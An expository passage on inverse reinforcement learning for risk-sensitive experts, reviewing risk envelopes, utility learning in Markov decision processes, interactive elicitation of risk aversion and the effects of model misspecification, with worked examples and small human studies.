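Every coherent risk measure equals the worst average cost over some set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope. For example, Gamble has even odds of paying 2 or 0. Its CVaR at level 0.75 is about 0.67, which is what it would pay on average if the chance of winning fell from ½ to ⅓. A risk-neutral expert's envelope contains only the true odds. The most cautious expert's envelope contains every possible set of odds, so this expert judges each action by its worst outcome.

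If the observer knows the payments, each choice narrows down the envelope. Let q be the lowest chance of winning in the expert's envelope. An expert who takes Steady, which pays 1, over a gamble for 2 has a q of at most ½. If the same expert accepts the gamble when a win pays 5, q is at least ⅕. Singh and colleagues do the same for continuous actions such as steering, using a linear program to find which part of the envelope each recorded action rules out. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, about 20 observed states were enough to recover the envelope accurately.

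An observer who doesn't know the payment h for a win can learn from a choice between Steady and Gamble only whether the product qh is above or below 1. Singh and colleagues' method also involves products of this kind when the cost function is unknown. They write the cost as a weighted sum of known features, and their linear program narrows down the products of weights and probabilities. Because the weights add up to 1 and so do the probabilities, summing the products over the probabilities estimates each weight, and summing them over the weights estimates each probability. The estimates are exact only if the program recovers the products exactly and the products factor into one set of weights and one set of probabilities. The program doesn't enforce this factoring. In a simulation with three features and 200 recorded choices, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones.

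The observer could find h more directly by watching the expert choose between High and various sure payments, with no gamble involved. Only the gamble would then depend on q. This method doesn't work for Pot, because every visit to Pot involves luck.

Singh and colleagues chose risk envelopes partly because they also describe ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. In an experiment by Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins the $10 prize. A utility function can't explain this, because the prizes are the same for both urns. An envelope can explain it, because someone who allows for a chance of red anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 in the second urn values either bet on it at $3, compared with $5 for the first urn.

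The drawback is that the observer can't tell whether an expert with a pessimistic envelope is cautious or simply wrong about the odds.

### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested their method on ten people in a driving simulator. The participants had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead randomly accelerated, braked or carried on as before, with a probability of 0.3 each, or changed lanes, with a probability of 0.1. The researchers fitted their model to one minute of each participant's driving and tested it on another minute. They compared it with a model that used the same features but assumed risk neutrality.

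The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the car ahead better for all ten participants, by 2.6 to 22 per cent and by about 11 per cent on average. The improvement tended to be largest for the more cautious drivers. The participant with the 22 per cent improvement stayed about six car lengths behind, and the inferred envelope gave braking a probability of roughly 0.5 to 0.85. A participant whom the method classed as risk-neutral stayed about three car lengths behind, and the two models predicted their driving about equally well.

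The trade-off between goals and attitude is visible in the weights that the two models inferred for two of the participants:

| What the driver wants to avoid | Participant 2, risk-neutral model | Participant 2, risk-sensitive model | Participant 5, risk-neutral model | Participant 5, risk-sensitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting too close | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Falling too far behind | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
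| Driving at a different speed | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Changing acceleration abruptly | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For Participant 2, the driver who stayed six car lengths behind, the weights hardly changed, so the better predictions came mostly from the envelope. Participant 5 often braked early. The risk-neutral model accounted for this with a fairly strong dislike of getting close and little concern about falling behind. When the model also allowed for caution, the weight on falling behind nearly tripled, so the same minute of driving led to quite different conclusions about what this driver wanted.

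The risk-sensitive model predicted better, which is some evidence for its weights, but the other car was equally likely to brake in both minutes. Changing that probability in the test would have shown whether the inferred attitude to risk still held. Singh and colleagues also didn't tell the participants the probabilities, so Participant 2 may have been cautious or may have overestimated how often the other car braked.

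*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) applies models of human decision-making from behavioural economics to MDPs. One of its two examples is about how ride-sharing passengers respond to changing prices, with transition probabilities and rewards based on a company's data. Singh and colleagues object that this approach requires the observer to choose the form of the risk measure and utility function beforehand.

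### Caution as a utility function

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe the expert's attitude with a utility function. Their expert chooses the policy that maximises

average of U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)

where H is the number of steps and each reward is between 0 and 1. U is continuous and strictly increasing, and they set U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H to fix its scale. A straight line describes a risk-neutral expert. A concave U, which flattens out as the total grows, describes one who dislikes risk, and a convex U describes one who likes it.

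The observer may know r and want to learn U, know U and want to learn r, or know neither. Lazzati and Metelli solve the problem with r known, which they call utility learning, and leave learning both to future work.

An expert's utility can be learned only when outcomes are random. If transitions are deterministic, each plan leads to one certain return. Every increasing utility ranks those returns in the same order, and so makes the same plans optimal. For example, demonstrations in a deterministic maze would look the same whether the expert was very cautious or very reckless.

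Even with chance, many utilities usually fit the same behaviour. To keep the usual payments, let the largest possible total be 2, so that U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2. An expert who takes Steady over Gamble at even odds must have

U(1) ≥ ½ · U(2) + ½ · U(0) = 1

The feasible set therefore contains every increasing utility with U(1) between 1 and 2. Lazzati and Metelli show that such sets can be too large for three purposes, and this example is enough to show why:

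- **Predicting behaviour in a new environment.** If the chance of winning rises to 3/4, Gamble is worth 1.5. The expert will gamble if U(1) is 1.2 but not if it is 1.8.
- **Imitating the expert.** If a learner assumes that U(1) is 1, it has no reason to prefer Steady to Gamble. If U(1) is really 1.9, gambling reduces the average utility from 1.9 to 1.
- **Judging how much the expert would value some behaviour.** The value of Steady could be anywhere from 1 to almost 2.

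Watching the expert in several environments narrows the set. If it still takes Steady when the chance of winning is 3/4 but gambles when the chance is 0.9, U(1) must lie between 1.5 and 1.8. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, when r is known, the observer can determine U completely from all the deterministic optimal policies for every possible reward and set of transition probabilities, given at least three states, two actions and two steps. Nobody could collect that much data, so U can be determined this way only in principle.

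An expert with a utility function can also reveal its attitude to risk by responding to earlier luck. Suppose it gambles after a win and plays safe after a loss, in the same state and with the same number of steps left. A lower payment for Gamble can't explain this, because it would make gambling less attractive in both cases. An expert that doesn't respond to past winnings may still be cautious, as one with an exponential utility is. The observer also has to know whether the expert won, which visits to Pot don't reveal.

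### Finding utilities that fit

Lazzati and Metelli measure how badly a utility fits by how much average utility the expert loses by not following the best policy for that utility. If U(1) were 0.8, an expert who takes Steady at even odds would lose 0.2, because Gamble's average utility would be 1. With several environments, they add up the losses.

Their first algorithm, CATY-UL, takes a candidate utility and reports whether its total loss is below a chosen threshold. The second, TRACTOR-UL, starts from any utility and searches for one that fits:

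1. Find the best policy for the current utility in each environment, adding the reward earned so far to the state.
2. Compare the return distribution of this policy with the expert's.
3. Lower the utility of returns that the policy gets more often than the expert, and raise the utility of returns that the expert gets more often.
4. Replace the result with the nearest increasing function whose slope stays within a fixed limit, and repeat.

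When the algorithm starts from U(1) = 0.8, the best policy gambles and never gets a return of 1, while the expert always does. The algorithm therefore raises U(1) until Steady becomes the best choice. It outputs the average of the utilities from all iterations.

With N environments, checking a single utility to within an error of ε takes on the order of N²H²/ε² recordings from each environment, apart from logarithmic factors. TRACTOR-UL has to consider all utilities with a slope of at most L and needs on the order of N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴, so halving its error takes 16 times as much data. Both algorithms also need samples of the environments' transitions. TRACTOR-UL guarantees that the expert's loss under the utility it returns is at most ε, but that utility may not be the expert's own.

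### What fifteen people said they would do

To test the model, Lazzati and Metelli gave 15 members of their laboratory a five-step problem with four levels. At each step, a participant could collect a payment and stay on the same level, collect twice as much with a 1 in 5 chance of dropping a level, or collect nothing for a 1 in 3 chance of moving up. The safe payments were 0, 30, 100 and 500 euros, from the lowest level to the highest. The participants, who knew all the rules, said which action they would take for various combinations of level, step and money earned so far.

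For 10 of the 15 participants, the answer depended on the money earned so far. This supports a model with history-dependent choices, but the evidence is limited because participants said what they would do rather than actually playing. Asking about the same situation with different amounts of money may also have encouraged them to vary their answers.

Lazzati and Metelli then compared four utilities by how far each participant's policy fell short of the best possible average utility. The average shortfall was 28 per cent for a straight line, 13 per cent for a square root, which is risk-averse, and 45 per cent for a square, which is risk-seeking. The fourth utility came from each participant's own answers to questions about one-off gambles, such as what chance of winning 5,000 euros would be as good as a sure 300. Its average shortfall was 22 per cent, and it did worse than the square root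 for 12 of the 15 participants.

The square root's lead partly reflects how Lazzati and Metelli measured the loss. If a policy always earns 36 per cent less than the best one, its measured loss is 36 per cent under the straight line, 20 per cent under the square root and 59 per cent under the square. The results for the one-off gambles are more informative, because they suggest that an attitude to risk measured in single choices doesn't transfer well to a sequence of choices. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people may not be able to apply the same utility consistently over five steps, and that the square root may happen to suit this problem.

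All four utilities fitted two participants' answers almost perfectly, with losses of about 1 per cent or less, so nobody could tell from those answers whether the two liked or disliked risk. When Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL on another participant's answers, the utility it found depended partly on where the search started.

Utility functions can also be poor models of people. Singh and colleagues cite a theorem by Rabin showing that slight caution about moderate stakes implies extreme caution about large ones. For example, someone with an exponential utility who is barely unwilling to accept an even chance of winning 110 or losing 100 would also refuse any gamble with an even chance of losing 800, however large the possible win. Few people are that cautious, so a utility fitted to small gambles may predict absurdly cautious choices about large ones.

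### When both the reward and the attitude are unknown

If the expert receives only one payment, r, its choices depend only on the utility of that payment, U(r). Suppose Middle, High and Low pay 1, 2 and 0, and the expert's utility is the square root of its total. The three payments have utilities of 1, 1.41 and 0. A risk-neutral expert for whom Middle, High and Low paid 1, 1.41 and 0 would make the same choices in any single gamble between them.

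Choices that involve more than one visit can separate these two experts. The first is indifferent between visiting Middle twice and visiting High and then Low, because both give a total of 2. The second prefers Middle twice, which gives 2 instead of 1.41. Choices between guaranteed totals therefore help to reveal the reward, and choices between gambles can then reveal the attitude to risk.

In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) let the observer choose the odds of each gamble and watch how the expert responds. They assume the observer has a finite list of possible combinations of costs and risk attitudes that includes the true one. The attitudes are distortion risk measures, such as CVaR, that put more weight on bad outcomes.

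Suppose two candidates are left. One is risk-neutral and values Middle at 1.5, and the other maximises CVaR at level 0.5 and values Middle at 1. Both value High at 2 and Low at 0. The obvious question is whether the expert would rather have Middle for certain or a gamble between High and Low. It doesn't help, because both candidates prefer the gamble exactly when the chance of High is above 3/4. A better question makes both options risky:

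| Option | Value to the risk-neutral candidate | Value to the cautious candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Middle with probability 0.8, otherwise Low | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| High with probability 0.62, otherwise Low | 1.24 | 0.48 |

The risk-neutral candidate takes the chance of High, while the cautious one takes the chance of Middle. Cheng and colleagues prove that such a question exists for any two different candidates, given some technical conditions, the most important being that there are at least three different costs. With only two, every candidate picks the action least likely to lead to the higher cost, so the observer can't learn the expert's attitude to risk from any question. A second theorem covers repeated decisions, where the observer also has to find out how strongly the expert discounts later costs.

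After each answer, their method reduces each candidate's weight in proportion to the exponential of its regret, which is how much worse the expert's answer would be than the best answer if that candidate were correct. They prove that the true candidate eventually receives all the weight, even if the questions are chosen at random. In simulations, this happened much faster when the questions were chosen to separate the leading candidates. The method is intended for automated financial advice, where a program could ask clients to choose between possible losses.

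The guarantee is stronger than most in IRL because it assumes that the expert never makes a mistake, that the true answer is among the candidates, and that the observer can set the odds at will. An observer working from recordings of a mouse or a driver can't set the odds. The theorem also assumes that each state has a fixed cost, so it doesn't cover Pot.

Lazzati and Metelli describe another joint result, by Cao, Wu and Xu (2024). It gives conditions under which continuous-time demonstrations identify two utility functions and the expert's time preference. In that result, the utility applies to the payment at each moment, so it can't represent an expert who cares about the total payment.

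### When the model of the expert is wrong

These results all assume that the observer has chosen the right kind of model for the expert. Skalse and Abate argue that no model of people will be exactly right, because fully explaining how preferences lead to behaviour would mean answering many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. The observer therefore needs to know whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward.

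Assuming the wrong attitude to risk can cause a substantial error in the inferred reward. Suppose an expert who maximises CVaR at level 0.5 is indifferent between Steady and Gamble when the chance of winning is 3/4. An observer who knows that the rewards for Middle and Low are 1 and 0, but assumes risk neutrality, solves 0.75h = 1 and infers that the reward for High is 1.33 instead of 2. This fits the observed indifference exactly. But the observer would then wrongly predict that the expert prefers a certain reward of 1.5 to a certain visit to High, even though this choice involves no risk.

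Such errors can also come from wrong assumptions about how the expert discounts later rewards. Most IRL methods assume the same discount factor at each step, but many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and more slowly later. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the expert led to large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the models improved, so a better model of risk may be useful even if it is imperfect.

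Learning the model of the expert from data is hard. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning the model and the reward in separate steps, and found serious practical difficulties. Learning both at once allows the degenerate solutions that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. For example, an expert who seeks the highest return under a reward r behaves exactly like one who seeks the lowest return under −r.

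### Goals that no Markovian reward expresses

Sometimes the observer can't fix the problem by choosing better numbers for the reward. An ordinary reward gives each situation a single number, regardless of what happened earlier. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that such a reward can't express most tasks with several objectives, most tasks that involve risk, or most "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

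In the state Last, the expert with rent to pay strictly prefers Steady after earning 1 and Gamble after earning nothing. Under an ordinary reward, the value of each action in Last doesn't depend on what came before, so both choices can be optimal only if the two actions have equal value. A method that assumes risk neutrality and an ordinary reward would therefore wrongly conclude that the expert is indifferent between them.

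Adding the running total to the state would solve this if the observer knew the reward. Lazzati and Metelli point out that an observer who doesn't know it would have to add the entire history of states and actions instead. When runs are long, the observer would rarely see the same history twice.
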